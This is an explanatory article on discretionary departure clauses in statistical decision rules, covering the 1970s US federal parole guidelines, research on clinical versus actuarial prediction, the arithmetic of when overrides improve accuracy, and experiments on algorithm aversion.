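# Discretionary departure clauses in statistical decision rules: acceptance, fairness and accuracy

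## What a departure clause is and where it is found

A statistical decision rule is a fixed procedure that combines recorded facts about a case into a score and turns the score into a recommended decision. For example, a parole board may give points for a prisoner's criminal record, age and work history, add them up, and use a table to find how many months the prisoner should serve. Designers normally choose the facts, and sometimes their weights, by looking at how earlier cases turned out.

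Many of these rules contain a departure clause, a provision that lets the decision-maker decide differently from what the rule recommends, usually on condition of giving reasons. A departure is a single decision that differs from the recommendation, and much of the literature calls it an override. The departure rate is the share of all cases in which the decision-maker departs. In a listed-category departure (a "policy override"), the case belongs to a category that the agency named in advance. For example, a probation service might put everyone convicted of a sexual offence under the closest supervision, whatever their score. In a case-by-case departure (a "discretionary override"), the decision-maker relies on their own judgment of the individual case. Case-by-case departures raise the harder questions, since a computer could carry out listed-category departures as an extra line in the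 rule.

Clauses of this sort exist in several fields besides parole:

- Probation and parole agencies set a person's supervision level from a risk score, and officers may raise or lower it. *Betting Against the Odds*, an article on the risk assessment of convicted adults, describes this power as important but largely understudied.
- Judges deciding on bail may see a risk score for the defendant and detain or release against it.
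- Employers rank applicants by test results, and managers may hire someone lower on the list.
- Universities compute an index from grades and test scores, and admissions committees may decide against it.
- Companies forecast sales with software, and planners may change the figure before anyone orders stock.

The case for having a rule at all rests on an old finding in psychology that when an expert and a formula use the same facts about the same people, the formula usually predicts at least as well. The psychologist Paul Meehl assembled the early evidence in a 1954 book, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the finding from the 1920s to the present. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors and counted the favourable ones. Of the men his count marked as likely to succeed on parole, 86 per cent did,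 compared with 85 and 80 per cent for two prison psychiatrists. Of those it marked as likely to fail, 51 per cent did, compared with 30 and 51 per cent for the psychiatrists. Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also support the finding. Grove and colleagues (2000) compared 136 predictions and found the formula clearly ahead in 46 per cent, the two roughly level in 48 per cent, and the expert clearly ahead in under 6 per cent. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) compared 48 predictions, and the corresponding shares were 52, 38 and 10 per cent.

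The older evidence on offenders is weaker than these figures suggest. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing reviews and found that two thirds of the studies in them dated from the 1980s or earlier, 89 per cent had serious methodological flaws, and many used legal or administrative decisions in place of expert predictions. A newer meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, avoids the last problem by including only studies that tested the tools and unstructured judgment on the same task. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgments, the tools' total scores predicted both violent offending and offending of any kind significantly better than unstructured judgment did.

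Recht also explains why the result is less surprising than it sounds. It applies when questions have a short list of possible answers, the facts are machine-readable, and researchers grade predictions on average. Under these conditions, the best forecast for people with identical recorded facts depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group, and an expert who knows nothing further can at best equal it. But an expert may have private information, meaning facts that the decision-maker has and the rule lacks. One example is what Meehl called the broken-leg case, where a rare and decisive fact is missing from the formula. These studies all compare a formula working alone with an expert working alone. A rule with a departure clause combines the two, so the general finding does not settle whether the clause helps or harms.

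### The federal parole guidelines of the 1970s

The best-documented early example comes from the US federal parole system. At the time, a judge set the outer limits of a prison term, and the US Board of Parole (renamed the US Parole Commission in 1976) chose the release date within them (Federal Judicial Center, *Sentencing Options Federal District Judges*, 1980). The Board tried out written guidelines in one region from October 1972 and extended them to all federal parole decisions at the end of 1973. The account below relies mainly on *Federal Parole Guidelines* (Hoffman, 1975), in which the Board's research director described how they worked.

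The statistical part was the "salient factor score", an estimate of how likely a prisoner was to do well after release. Hoffman and Beck (1974) describe in *Parole Decision-Making* how they built it. Clerks coded the files of people who had left federal prisons in 1970, and the researchers tracked outcomes over the following two years. They counted an outcome as favourable if the person had no new conviction with a sentence of sixty days or more, no return to prison for breaking parole conditions, and no outstanding warrant for absconding. They kept nine of 66 candidate variables, excluding some predictive ones, such as arrests without a conviction, because using them against an individual seemed unethical. They then added up points, as Burgess had, because earlier comparisons had found that more elaborate mathematics predicted no better on new cases and because simple addition leaves less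 room for mistakes.

| Fact about the prisoner | Points (version of late 1975) |
|---|---|
| Prior convictions | none 2; one or two 1; three or more 0 |
| Prior incarcerations | none 2; one or two 1; three or more 0 |
| Age at first commitment | 18 or older 1; younger 0 |
| Present offence involved auto theft | no 1; yes 0 |
| Parole ever revoked, or new commitment while on parole | no 1; yes 0 |
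| History of heroin or opiate dependence | no 1; yes 0 |
| Finished 12th grade or an equivalent | yes 1; no 0 |
| Six months' work or full-time school in the last two years outside | yes 1; no 0 |
| Plans to live with spouse or children | yes 1; no 0 |

For example, a 20-year-old man enters prison for the first time, for stealing a car. He has one earlier conviction (1 point), no earlier incarceration (2) and a first commitment after his eighteenth birthday (1). He gets no point for his offence because it was car theft (0). He has never been on parole (1) and has never depended on opiates (1). He left school early (0), held a job for eight of the past 24 months (1) and will live alone (0). His score is 7 out of 11.

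The Board sorted scores into four bands: poor (0 to 3), fair (4 to 5), good (6 to 8) and very good (9 to 11). Hoffman and Beck checked the bands on 1,581 people whose records had not been used to build the score. From the lowest band to the highest, 55, 68, 79 and 91 per cent of people had favourable outcomes. The bands separate better risks from worse ones, but even in the lowest band more people succeeded than failed. Hoffman and Beck compared the score to a weather report, in which a 60 per cent chance of rain helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella but leaves open whether it will rain that day.

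The four bands formed one axis of a grid, and six categories of offence severity, from low to greatest, formed the other. Each cell gave the range of months that a prisoner with good conduct in prison would customarily serve. Car theft counted as moderate, so the man with 7 points could expect to serve 16 to 20 months, compared with 12 to 16 if he had scored 9. Extortion counted as very high severity, and the range for a score of 3 or less was 55 to 65 months. The greatest category had no ranges because its cases were few and varied too much, so the examiners had to extrapolate.

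The months in the grid had a different origin from the score. Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues report in *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making* that the Board began by tabulating its own decisions from the preceding two years. Anybody could check the score, which was a forecast, against later convictions. But the grid recorded the Board's customary practice, including how much punishment it thought an offence deserved, so no follow-up study could show that 16 months was correct and 22 a mistake.

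The examiners who heard the case could depart at either point. If they thought the score was substantially wrong, they could replace it with their own estimate of the risk. They could also accept both ratings and still choose a release date outside the range. They had to give reasons either way. The usual grounds for an earlier release were mitigating features of the offence, exceptional achievement in prison programmes, serious medical problems, time already served in state custody, or a judgment that the prisoner was a better risk than the score indicated. The grounds for a later release were largely the reverse. Hoffman prints a sample notice to a prisoner with a high-severity rating for multiple car thefts, a score of 4 and a range of 26 to 32 months. The examiners went above the range because the thefts were part of a large criminal conspiracy and the man had two recent disciplinary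 infractions.

Both reasons concern matters outside the score, and the second concerns prison conduct, which the guidelines allowed as a reason to leave the range. A departure rate therefore includes both disagreements about risk and cases that the guidelines were designed to leave to the examiners.

In the first half of 1975, examiners departed in 16.2 per cent of 5,993 initial hearings. The figures below for 1978 and 1980 come from the *Report of the United States Parole Commission*, and the later ones from the *Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics 1997* (1997).

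| Period | Initial hearings | Above the range | Below the range | Departure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 1975 | 5,993 | 7.5% | 8.7% | 16.2% |
| Fiscal year 1978 | 11,790 | 10.6% | 10.1% | 20.7% |
| Fiscal year 1980 | 10,376 | 10.8% | 6.6% | 17.4% |
| Fiscal year 1987 | 13,029 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| Fiscal year 1996 | 662 | 24.8% | 2.4% | 27.2% |

These counts cover only discretionary departures, and so exclude decisions where the sentence left the Commission no choice, for instance when a prisoner's term ran out before the range began. In the 1970s examiners used the clause about equally to lengthen and to shorten time in prison, but by 1987 more than four departures in five kept the prisoner in longer. The total rate could have fallen without examiners becoming more obedient, because the Commission kept changing the grid. Its revision of June 1979 moved some offences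 to another severity category and split others to reflect aggravating or mitigating circumstances, so the grid could then account for some facts that had once called for a departure. The 1996 figure is based on a small remnant of the former caseload and is probably a poor guide to how the system worked at its height.

A national rate can also hide large regional differences. In fiscal 1979 the Southeast and South Central regions departed about equally often, in 22.6 and 21.6 per cent of initial hearings. But the Southeast went below the range in 15.9 per cent of hearings and above it in 6.7 per cent, while South Central went below in 6.6 per cent and above in 15.0 per cent. Differences in the prisoners may explain part of this, but they would have to be large to explain a near-perfect reversal.

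### Appeals, advice, scored judgments and mistakes

People easily confuse a departure clause with other arrangements that also let human judgment into a rule.

A departure clause gives power to the person who makes the original decision. An appeal comes later, at the request of the person affected, and lets someone else check how that power was used. A federal prisoner could appeal to a regional commissioner and then to a National Appeals Board, on grounds such as a wrongly applied guideline, wrong facts, or a departure that the stated reasons did not support. In practice, an appeal body can also exercise discretion of its own. The GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, noted that the Appeals Board reversed about 27 per cent of regional decisions between fiscal 1978 and 1980. The GAO reviewed 200 of the appealed cases, about 60 per cent of which had been reversed, and found no evidence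 that the regional commissioners had misapplied the guidelines or judged unsoundly.

Advice is harder to tell apart from a rule with a clause, because in both cases the decision-maker has the last word. If the decision-maker gives no reason for departing from the recommendation, it stands under a rule with a clause but can be ignored if it is only advice. *The Future of Parole in America* (2017) reports that a majority of parole authorities have adopted guidelines or risk tools, but that these are advisory and often fail to create any real presumption of release. A high rate of disagreement with such a tool is not evidence about departure clauses, because decision-makers did not have to justify disagreeing.

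Judgment can also enter the score as an item. For example, an examiner might rate a prisoner's attitude from 0 to 2 and add the rating to the other points. The examiner's opinion then affects the score in every case, but only within the limit the rule sets, and the total still determines the recommendation. A departure, by contrast, occurs in a minority of cases and can outweigh all the items together. The federal grid allowed departures and also required judgment within the rule, because examiners had to place an unlisted offence by comparing it with listed ones.

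A mistake in applying the rule is not a departure. Beck and Hoffman (Federal Probation, 1985) separate calculating the range from deciding whether to stay in it. They had researchers rescore 100 hearings from 1982 without seeing the examiners' results. The researchers and examiners reached the same range in 86 cases. The other 14 differed because of an unclear guideline, a poor file or an examiner's error. Where ranges go wrong that often, some decisions that look compliant will not be, and the published departure rate will include some errors in both directions.

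### Accuracy, acceptance and outcomes

Researchers usually express the accuracy of a risk score as its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome ranks above a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three parolees with scores of 9, 7 and 4 succeed and two with scores of 5 and 2 fail, there are six ways to pair a success with a failure. The success has the higher score in every pair except the 4 and the 5, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83.

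If an examiner departs in one case and moves the person with 4 points up to 6, every pair is in the right order and the AUC rises to 1. If she instead moves the person with 2 points up to 8, only three pairs remain in order and the AUC drops to 0.5. Researchers can make this comparison on real cases by computing the AUC for the original scores and for the scores after departures. For the federal score, the counts that Hoffman and Beck give for the four bands yield an AUC of about 0.66, with ties counted as half. That is usefully better than chance, but a well-informed examiner could still improve on it considerably, and a badly informed one could lower it. The AUC measures only the order of the cases, so it would not change if every forecast were ten percentage points too optimistic.

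A departure clause may affect a rule's accuracy, its acceptance and its perceived fairness, and evidence about one of these is not evidence about the others. Decision-makers may be more willing to adopt a rule, and to follow it in ordinary cases, if they can depart from it in unusual ones. The people they judge may also see the procedure as fairer, whether or not they like the result. Researchers call this perceived procedural fairness.

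Outcomes in the world, such as how many people go to prison or stay there, how many reoffend, and who gets the job, are a separate question. Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements*, treat them separately because some policymakers hope that risk tools will reduce incarceration and reoffending, while others fear that they will widen racial and ethnic disparities. A more accurate rating may not change these outcomes. In six of the 14 disputed cases in Beck and Hoffman's study, for example, the prisoner's sentence ended before the researchers' range began, so a different range would not have changed the release date.

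Each of these effects also depends on whether the clause is compared with the same rule strictly followed, a rule that everybody ignores, or unaided judgment, where the decision-maker has no score. A clause under which examiners make the ranking slightly worse looks bad next to strict adherence, but it may still look good next to an ignored rule if the examiners would have disregarded a rule that allowed no departures.

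## When departing from a rule can improve accuracy

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for sometimes overruling a formula. In his 1954 book, as Recht retells it, an actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance close to zero and will be right to ignore the table. Meehl returned to the example in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, and explained that even a good formula would leave out broken legs because they are so rare. The researcher who built the formula may have had no cases in the sample, and so no way to estimate what weight to give them.

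The professor's broken leg is a good reason to depart from the rule because it is rare, easy to see and almost certain to stop him going. If a fact is common, the rule's designers had enough cases to test it, and they may have left it out because it did not help. A plaster cast is easy to see, so the decision-maker is unlikely to conclude wrongly that someone has a broken leg. Only a strong fact can overturn a 90 per cent forecast. A heavy cold might lower the professor's chance of going from 90 to 60 per cent, but the best guess would still be that he goes.

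In parole, a prisoner who has had a stroke and can no longer walk comes close to a broken-leg case. An examiner's feeling that a prisoner has changed is not close to one, because examiners often have such feelings, two examiners may disagree about the same prisoner, and some prisoners who seem to have changed will reoffend.

Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at noticing unusual facts, but he wrote at the end of the book that somebody has to count how often they are right when they say a case is different. He held that "always the actuary will have the final word," so if clinicians do worse than the table in those cases, we should ignore them.

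### How often the rule must be wrong

Simple arithmetic turns Meehl's test into a condition. Suppose that every decision is a yes or a no and that both kinds of mistake cost the same. Let *d* be the departure rate, and let *a* be the share of the departed cases in which the rule was right. With only two possible answers, departing from a right recommendation always creates a mistake, and departing from a wrong one always corrects it. Departures therefore lose *da* of all cases and gain *d*(1 − *a*), so the change in accuracy is

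*d*(1 − *a*) − *da* = *d*(1 − 2*a*).

Departures improve accuracy only if *a*, the share of those cases in which the rule was right, is below one half. For example, if a board departs from the rule in 10 per cent of cases and the rule was right in 40 per cent of them, accuracy rises by two percentage points. If the rule was right in 60 per cent of them, accuracy falls by two points.

The condition applies only to the cases in which the decision-maker departs from the rule. A rule that is right in 75 per cent of all cases might be right in only 20 per cent of those that a well-informed decision-maker picks out. The condition is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, as with a prison term in months, because the decision-maker may replace one wrong answer with another.

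Mistakes often differ in how much harm they do. Let *R* be the harm from following a wrong recommendation, *D* the harm from departing from a right one, and *a* the share of departures in which the rule is right. Departures then help if (1 − *a*)*R* is greater than *aD*, so *a* must be below *R*/(*R* + *D*). Suppose a court thinks it three times as bad to release a defendant who then commits a violent crime as to detain one who would have committed none. If the rule recommends release and the judge detains, *R* is 3 and *D* is 1, so such departures help as long as the rule is right in fewer than 75 per cent of them. If the rule recommends detention and the judge releases, *R* is 1 and *D* is 3, so the limit drops to 25 per cent.

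The rule may already allow for a mistaken release being worse than a mistaken detention. If its designers shared the court's view of how much worse, they would have set it to recommend detention for anyone whose risk was above 25 per cent. A judge who then detains someone with a 15 per cent risk "to be safe" counts the same difference twice. To justify the departure, she needs some further fact that raises the risk above 25 per cent.

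Someone who is good at spotting exceptions can still make a rule less accurate, as a hypothetical example shows. Assume again that all errors are equally bad. Of 1,000 cases, 20 are true exceptions, in which the rule is wrong. In the other 980, the rule is right 75 per cent of the time. The decision-maker spots 16 of the 20 exceptions, but also departs from the rule in 49 ordinary cases that she mistakes for exceptions.

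| Group of cases | Number | Right if the rule is strictly followed | Right with her departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions she spots | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Exceptions she misses | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary cases in which she departs | 49 | 36.75 | 12.25 |
| Ordinary cases in which she follows the rule | 931 | 698.25 | 698.25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 735 | 726.5 |

She finds four fifths of the exceptions and raises a false alarm in only 5 per cent of ordinary cases, yet the clause results in about 8.5 fewer correct decisions. Ordinary cases outnumber exceptions by 49 to one, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more mistaken departures than sound ones. Each departure in an ordinary case loses half a correct decision on average, so her 16 successes would offset 32 of them. Users have to be more selective when the rule is more accurate, because each mistaken departure then does more harm. If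 the rule were right in 90 per cent of ordinary cases, the same 16 successes would offset only 20 departures.

Whether the clause improves accuracy also depends on what we compare it with. If she would have been right in 650 cases without any score, using the rule with the clause gives over 76 more correct decisions than that, but fewer than following the rule strictly.

### Judgments made from the same facts

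The example assumes that she has no skill at telling which ordinary cases the rule gets wrong. If she had a little skill, so that the rule was right in 66 per cent of her 49 ordinary departures instead of 75, she would roughly break even. But older research on judgment suggests that people have very little of this skill when they work from the same facts as the rule.

Much of that research uses the "lens model", which splits a person's judgments into parts. Researchers give a judge a set of cases, each described by the same few numbers, such as grades and test scores, and ask for a prediction in each case. They then find the linear formula, or weighted sum of those numbers, that best reproduces the judge's predictions. Part of what remains is inconsistency, since the same judge may rate the same file differently on another day. The rest is stable and could reflect intuition or recognition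 of patterns, such as a belief that low grades matter only when test scores are also low. If experts could see exceptions in the file that a weighted sum misses, their skill would show up in this stable remainder. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report that studies consistently found the remainder unrelated to accuracy, and that only the part the linear formula reproduced was related to the outcomes.

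If so, a formula that imitates an expert should predict better than the expert. Goldberg, in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their profiles on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. For 26 of the 29, the formula imitating the psychologist did better than the psychologist. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, lists this result with similar ones. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

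| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Formula with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (clinical psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (students at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (students at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by professors (Oregon admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

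The imitation applies only the judge's own policy, in the same way every time, so it must do better because it leaves out the judge's departures from that policy. Dawes also tried formulas with random weights, keeping only the direction of each fact (higher grades always counted in an applicant's favour, for example). On average these did about as well as the imitations. He concluded that experts are good at knowing which facts to look at and which way each one points, but bad at adding them up. An officer who departs from the score because the facts already in it seem to add up differently for this person is therefore relying on the weakest part of expert judgment.

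Ganzach (1998) points out that in Goldberg's data, the 29 psychologists' judgments had some accuracy that linear formulas did not capture. In Robert Libby's study of bankruptcy, which Dawes also discusses, loan officers classified 74 per cent of firms correctly and the formulas imitating them 72 per cent, although Goldberg reversed the result by rescaling the financial ratios. It is therefore safer to say that the part of judgment these formulas miss adds little accuracy than that it adds none. Lens model studies also test only judgments made from a fixed list of coded facts, so they do not show what happens when a judge notices something outside that list, such as a broken leg.

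A few early experiments came closer to a departure clause by giving people a rule and letting them try to improve on it. In 1968 Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for separating psychosis from neurosis on the MMPI, and their judgments were less accurate than the rule. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, ran a parallel test with baseball. They asked participants to identify the winner of the National League's most valuable player award in seasons between 1940 and 1961. They told participants, correctly, that among the candidates who were not pitchers, the one whose team finished higher had won 70 per cent of the time. They chose that figure because it was close to the accuracy of Goldberg's rule.

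Anyone who followed the baseball rule on every question would have given 14 correct answers. Dawes and colleagues report that both the experts and the non-experts averaged fewer. The experts did worse than the non-experts, apparently because they used the rule less often. Yet they were more likely to remember who had actually won, which is about the best private information a person could have. Their knowledge may have helped them on some questions and made them overconfident on others.

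These experiments only weakly support a general claim, and Dawes and colleagues regret that researchers had tried so few settings. Participants could also disregard the rule at will, so the results are better evidence about advice than about a clause that requires reasons for departing from the rule.

Dawes suggests several reasons why experts trust their exceptions too much. People remember the student who succeeded despite poor scores and forget those who failed. An admissions officer who backs a candidate may also see the candidate do well, partly because the programme is good, and take this as proof of good judgment. The rule's mistakes are easy to see afterwards. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor gave up Goldberg's MMPI rule because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had done better. A rule that is right 70 per cent of the time will make many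 obvious errors, but the staff could have improved on it only by recognising them beforehand.

### The Oregon admissions check

Dawes had a chance to test exceptions on his own colleagues. Among graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, he found that a formula based on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college predicted professors' later ratings with a correlation of 0.38. The correlation for the admissions committee's ratings was 0.19, although only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings that he could compare. He also found that a cut-off score could have screened out 55 per cent of the applicants whom the committee considered and rejected, without losing anyone it accepted.

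The department wanted to adopt the cut-off, but Dawes first checked it on the next year's applicants. As Dawes and colleagues describe it, he told the other committee members that they would see only applicants who had met the cut-off. He then secretly included any applicant below it who seemed to have a strength that grades and test scores did not reflect. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a realistic chance of admission.

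Dawes and colleagues' explanation is that for every applicant below the cutoff with a special strength, there was another above it with a comparable one. An unusual talent looks much less like a broken leg when a committee member reads all the files instead of just one. Dawes also made the ethical point that a department that admits a low scorer for a special talent automatically rejects someone with a higher score, who may have had an equally impressive talent that nobody took the trouble to look for.

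When places are limited, a committee that departs from the rule to accept a low scorer has to show that he would do better than the person he displaces, not just that he would do well. A parole board usually does not have to make this comparison, because releasing one prisoner does not oblige it to keep another.

The Oregon check is rather limited evidence. It covered one department in one year, and Dawes chose the exceptions himself. It also measured them by the ratings of a committee that had predicted later performance poorly. The check shows that a departure clause would have changed few or no decisions in that department. We do not know how the rejected applicants would have performed as students.

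### What the decision-maker knows and the rule lacks

Many defenders of expert judgment would accept most of this evidence but object that it leaves out the private information a manager or doctor often has in practice. Experiments that give the expert and the rule the same file remove this advantage.

The best-known support comes from business. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) studied five forecasting situations in companies and found that combining the model's forecast with the manager's beat either one alone in all five. On average, the combination's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, was 0.09 higher than that of the better single forecast, an improvement of 16 per cent. They also assessed giving each forecast half the weight. If the model predicts sales of 1,000 coats and the manager predicts 1,400, the company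 plans for 1,200. According to Dawes and colleagues, Blattberg and Hoch recognised that their managers clearly had more information than the models, and called this extra information "intuition".

This is good evidence that managers know something useful, but weaker evidence for a departure clause, because nobody had to decide when to depart. The manager's forecast counted for half in every case, however sure she was of it, and the model's forecast counted for the other half. Averaging therefore resembles a rule that includes the manager's judgment as a scored item. Under a departure clause, the manager could have replaced 1,000 with 1,400 outright, and the company would have borne her full error if she was wrong.

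Doctors have also outperformed formulas in a few medical studies. In a 1989 study by Brannen, Godfrey and Goetter, a scoring system for critically ill patients called APACHE-II predicted outcomes less well than a specialist who had taken the patient's history and examined them. In another study from the same year, by Sutton, a diagnostic formula did worse than doctors who saw the patients. Dawes and colleagues accept both results as exceptions to the usual pattern, but suggest that the doctors may have done better because they noticed useful signs that nobody had entered into the formula.

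Having more information does not guarantee better predictions, though. J. Carroll and colleagues studied parole in Pennsylvania, where interviewers read prisoners' records, met them in 1977 and 1978, and rated their prospects and the danger they posed. About a quarter of those released failed within a year, and Dawes and colleagues report that none of the ratings predicted any of the outcomes, with the largest correlation being 0.06. A formula using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) reached 0.22, which is also poor. The interviewers were somewhat better at predicting the seriousness of new crimes, with a correlation of 0.27 among those who committed one, but whether a man had used heroin in the past reached 0.45. Nobody could observe how the men who stayed in prison would have behaved, but the board granted parole in 84.7 per cent of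 the cases it decided, so the study covers most of them.

Dawes and colleagues also reply that useful private information belongs in the rule. If doctors learn something from examining patients, they can record it as a number, and researchers can test whether it improves the forecast. This works even for impressions, such as how much an interviewer liked a candidate. A 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn shows what an agency might gain. Specialists looked at biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then usually fatal, and rated each slide on nine features and for overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the separate features modestly predicted survival. The specialists had noticed useful information in the slides but failed to use it well in their overall ratings. Hogarth (2006), in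 *On ignoring scientific evidence*, adds that the formula depended on the specialists, because there was no other way to measure those features.

Dana and Thomas (2006, *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*) argue that clinicians provide information that tables of past frequencies cannot capture, but that a mechanical rule should still determine the final decision. In one of their two studies, formulas built only from clinicians' speculations performed well against formulas fitted to data. In the other, people's overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their own smaller judgments.

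The reply works best for recurring information. If parole examiners often depart because a prisoner has a firm job offer, the agency can record job offers, test whether they improve predictions, and give them points if they do. A newer version of the intensive-care score, APACHE-III, later outperformed doctors' judgment of who would survive to leave hospital, which is at least consistent with the reply. But nobody can estimate a weight for a fact that turns up once in several thousand cases, which was Meehl's reason for using the broken leg example. Hogarth, who otherwise firmly favors formulas, also accepts that for some problems nobody can build an adequate statistical model, and that judgment is then necessarily better. Even when a fact is common, an agency needs time to collect the data and must keep making decisions in the meantime. The accuracy case for a departure clause is therefore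 strongest for rare and decisive facts, and for newly important ones until the agency can revise the rule.

### Recht's objection to scoring by averages

Recht accepts the evidence for formulas but thinks the comparison was set up in their favor. Once we agree to score predictions on average, someone who counts past cases carefully is bound to do well. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines which procedure is best. Meehl's treatment of the broken leg follows the same logic, since he lets the clinician take the leg into account but still scores the clinician's predictions on average.

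Recht argues that statistical rules go out of date as the population changes, and notes that medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. An outdated rule is wrong more often, so more departures from it will improve accuracy. Dawes and colleagues would answer that researchers can update a formula from its results, whereas clinicians seldom find out how their clients fared years later, but this applies only if somebody maintains the formula. Recht also warns that practitioners who spend their time deferring to rules may lose their expertise. If he is right, following the rule erodes the skill that a departure clause depends on, and decision-makers may be worst at recognising a broken leg after years of rarely having to look for one.

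His deeper objection is that accuracy leaves out some of what decision-makers properly care about. Judges and doctors often consider benefits that no one has scored, and the person in front of them cares more about the effect on their own life than about the average. Suppose a judge releases a high-risk defendant because she is the only carer for a disabled child, and the defendant then misses her court date. The arithmetic above counts this departure as a mistake because the rule's forecast was right. But the judge may have accepted the forecast and thought the child's welfare was worth the risk, and an accuracy test cannot show whether she was right about that. Meehl's demand to count the results still applies when a judge departs because she thinks the forecast is wrong, and concern for the individual should also extend to a defendant she detains on a mistaken hunch.

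## Whether decision-makers accept a rule more readily if they may depart from it

A rule improves decisions only if people use it, and many professionals do not. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey in which only 31 per cent of 183 clinical psychologists used a formula for clinical predictions. *Holistic and mechanical combination in psychological assessment* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) cites an older survey of 163 psychologists who assessed individual job candidates. Only 2.5 per cent let a formula settle the prediction, but another 42 per cent looked at a formula's result and made up their own minds.

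A departure clause might therefore improve decisions overall, even if most departures make them worse, because staff who would refuse a strict rule might accept one they can depart from.

Dietvorst and colleagues had reason to expect this from experiments they published in 2015. Most participants were willing to rely on an algorithm when they knew nothing about its record. After seeing it make mistakes, they were much more likely to choose a human forecast, even if they had also seen the human do worse. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". If people dislike having to accept mistakes they can foresee, they may tolerate an imperfect algorithm when they can depart from it.

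### Experiments with adjustable forecasts

In the first of their three later experiments, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real American high school students in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. They could also use a statistical model that used the same nine facts and that analysts had built from the records of thousands of students. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their own average error was 5 percentiles or less, and $1 less for every further 5 percentiles.

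Most participants had to choose in advance whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for all 20 students. The researchers varied how much people who chose the model could change its forecasts. The second experiment repeated the task with 816 people recruited online, for a maximum bonus of 50 cents, and tested tighter limits on those changes.

| Experiment | What people could do if they chose the model | Share choosing the model | Average change to its forecasts by those who chose it |
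|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 32% | none |
| First | Overrule up to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 percentiles |
| First | Move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 percentiles |
| Second | Nothing | 47% | none |
| Second | Move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |
| Second | Move every forecast by up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
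| Second | Move every forecast by up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |

In both experiments, the groups that could change the model's forecasts made significantly smaller errors than the group that could not. They were no better at forecasting, but more of them chose to use the model. Another group in the first experiment was not asked to choose whether to use the model. They saw each of its forecasts and could use it however they liked. They moved the forecasts by 8.2 percentiles on average, and none of them had an average error above 28. Very large errors were much more common among people who had chosen not to use the model.

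In the second experiment, cutting the permitted adjustment from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. People seem to want some say over the result but, within this range, to care little how much. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in a supplementary experiment that limited the number of forecasts people could overrule. They did not test limits below 2 percentiles, and at some point a limit must become too tight for people to feel they have any control.

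An agency may be able to write a very narrow clause and still get nearly all of the acceptance, but a small adjustment to every forecast is different from a departure. A parole examiner who learns that a prisoner can no longer walk needs to change the decision completely in that one case, and a two-point adjustment would not help her. The version in which people could overrule up to half of the forecasts is the closest to a departure clause. In an earlier draft, Dietvorst and colleagues report that those who chose it overruled 8.5 of the 20 forecasts on average. That is a departure rate of about 43 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for federal parole examiners in early 1975. Unlike the examiners, however, the participants did not have to give reasons.

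The third experiment, with 818 online participants, tested whether people still accept a model after using it. They first made ten forecasts by a randomly assigned method. Some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, some could move them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could change them freely. All participants then learned their average error and chose a method for ten more forecasts.

The first round gives the fairest comparison with a strictly followed rule, because nobody chose their own method. The people who had to accept the model's forecasts made the smallest errors. Their errors were significantly smaller than those of the people with complete freedom, but the small difference from the group with the 10-percentile limit could have been due to chance. The people who had to accept the forecasts were also clearly less satisfied with the method than either of the other groups,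 which were about equally satisfied.

In the second round, over 80 per cent of every group chose to use the model in some way. Among people who had been free to adjust it in the first round, 30 per cent chose to follow it strictly, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been made to follow it. Being able to adjust the model may have made people think better of it. But the people who had been made to follow it had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how hard the task was.

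| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model strictly followed | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
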